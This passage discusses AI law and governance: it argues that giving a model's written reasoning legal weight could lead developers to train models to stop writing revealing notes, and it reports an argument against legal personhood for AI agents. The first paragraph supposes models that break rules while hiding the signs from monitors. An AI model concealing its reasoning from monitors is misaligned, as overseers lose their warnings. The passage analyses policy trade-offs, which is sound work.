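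Giving a model's written reasoning legal weight could also make it less informative. If a note such as "this is forbidden" could cause a developer to lose a lawsuit, the developer would have a reason to train its models not to write such notes. The models might still break the rules, but monitors would lose some of their best warnings.

In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues against treating legal personhood as the solution. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personhood, but it has always worked through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. A court could treat the agent's conduct as intentional and still have nobody to hold responsible, unless the law also required someone to answer for the agent.
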